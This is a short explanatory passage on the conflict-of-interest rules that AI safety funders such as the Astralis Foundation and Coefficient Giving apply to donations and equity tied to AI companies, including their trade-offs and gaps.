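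### Rules on conflicts of interest

Donors who own or work for AI companies are now the most likely source of large new gifts, and several organisations have rules about taking their money. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. Manifund reports that no single donor dominates its pooled funds.

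Astralis can therefore support criticism of any AI company without worrying about its income. But it gives up donations from Anthropic's founders and staff, who may soon have more to give than all the field's current funders. The rule also seems not to cover outside investors, who could own a large stake in an AI company without working there.

By default, Coefficient Giving donates its equity in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, and the sums could be large. According to Manifund, the grantmaker plans to invest several hundred million dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is unknown. The default allows exceptions and does not cover Moskovitz and Tuna's older stake in Anthropic.
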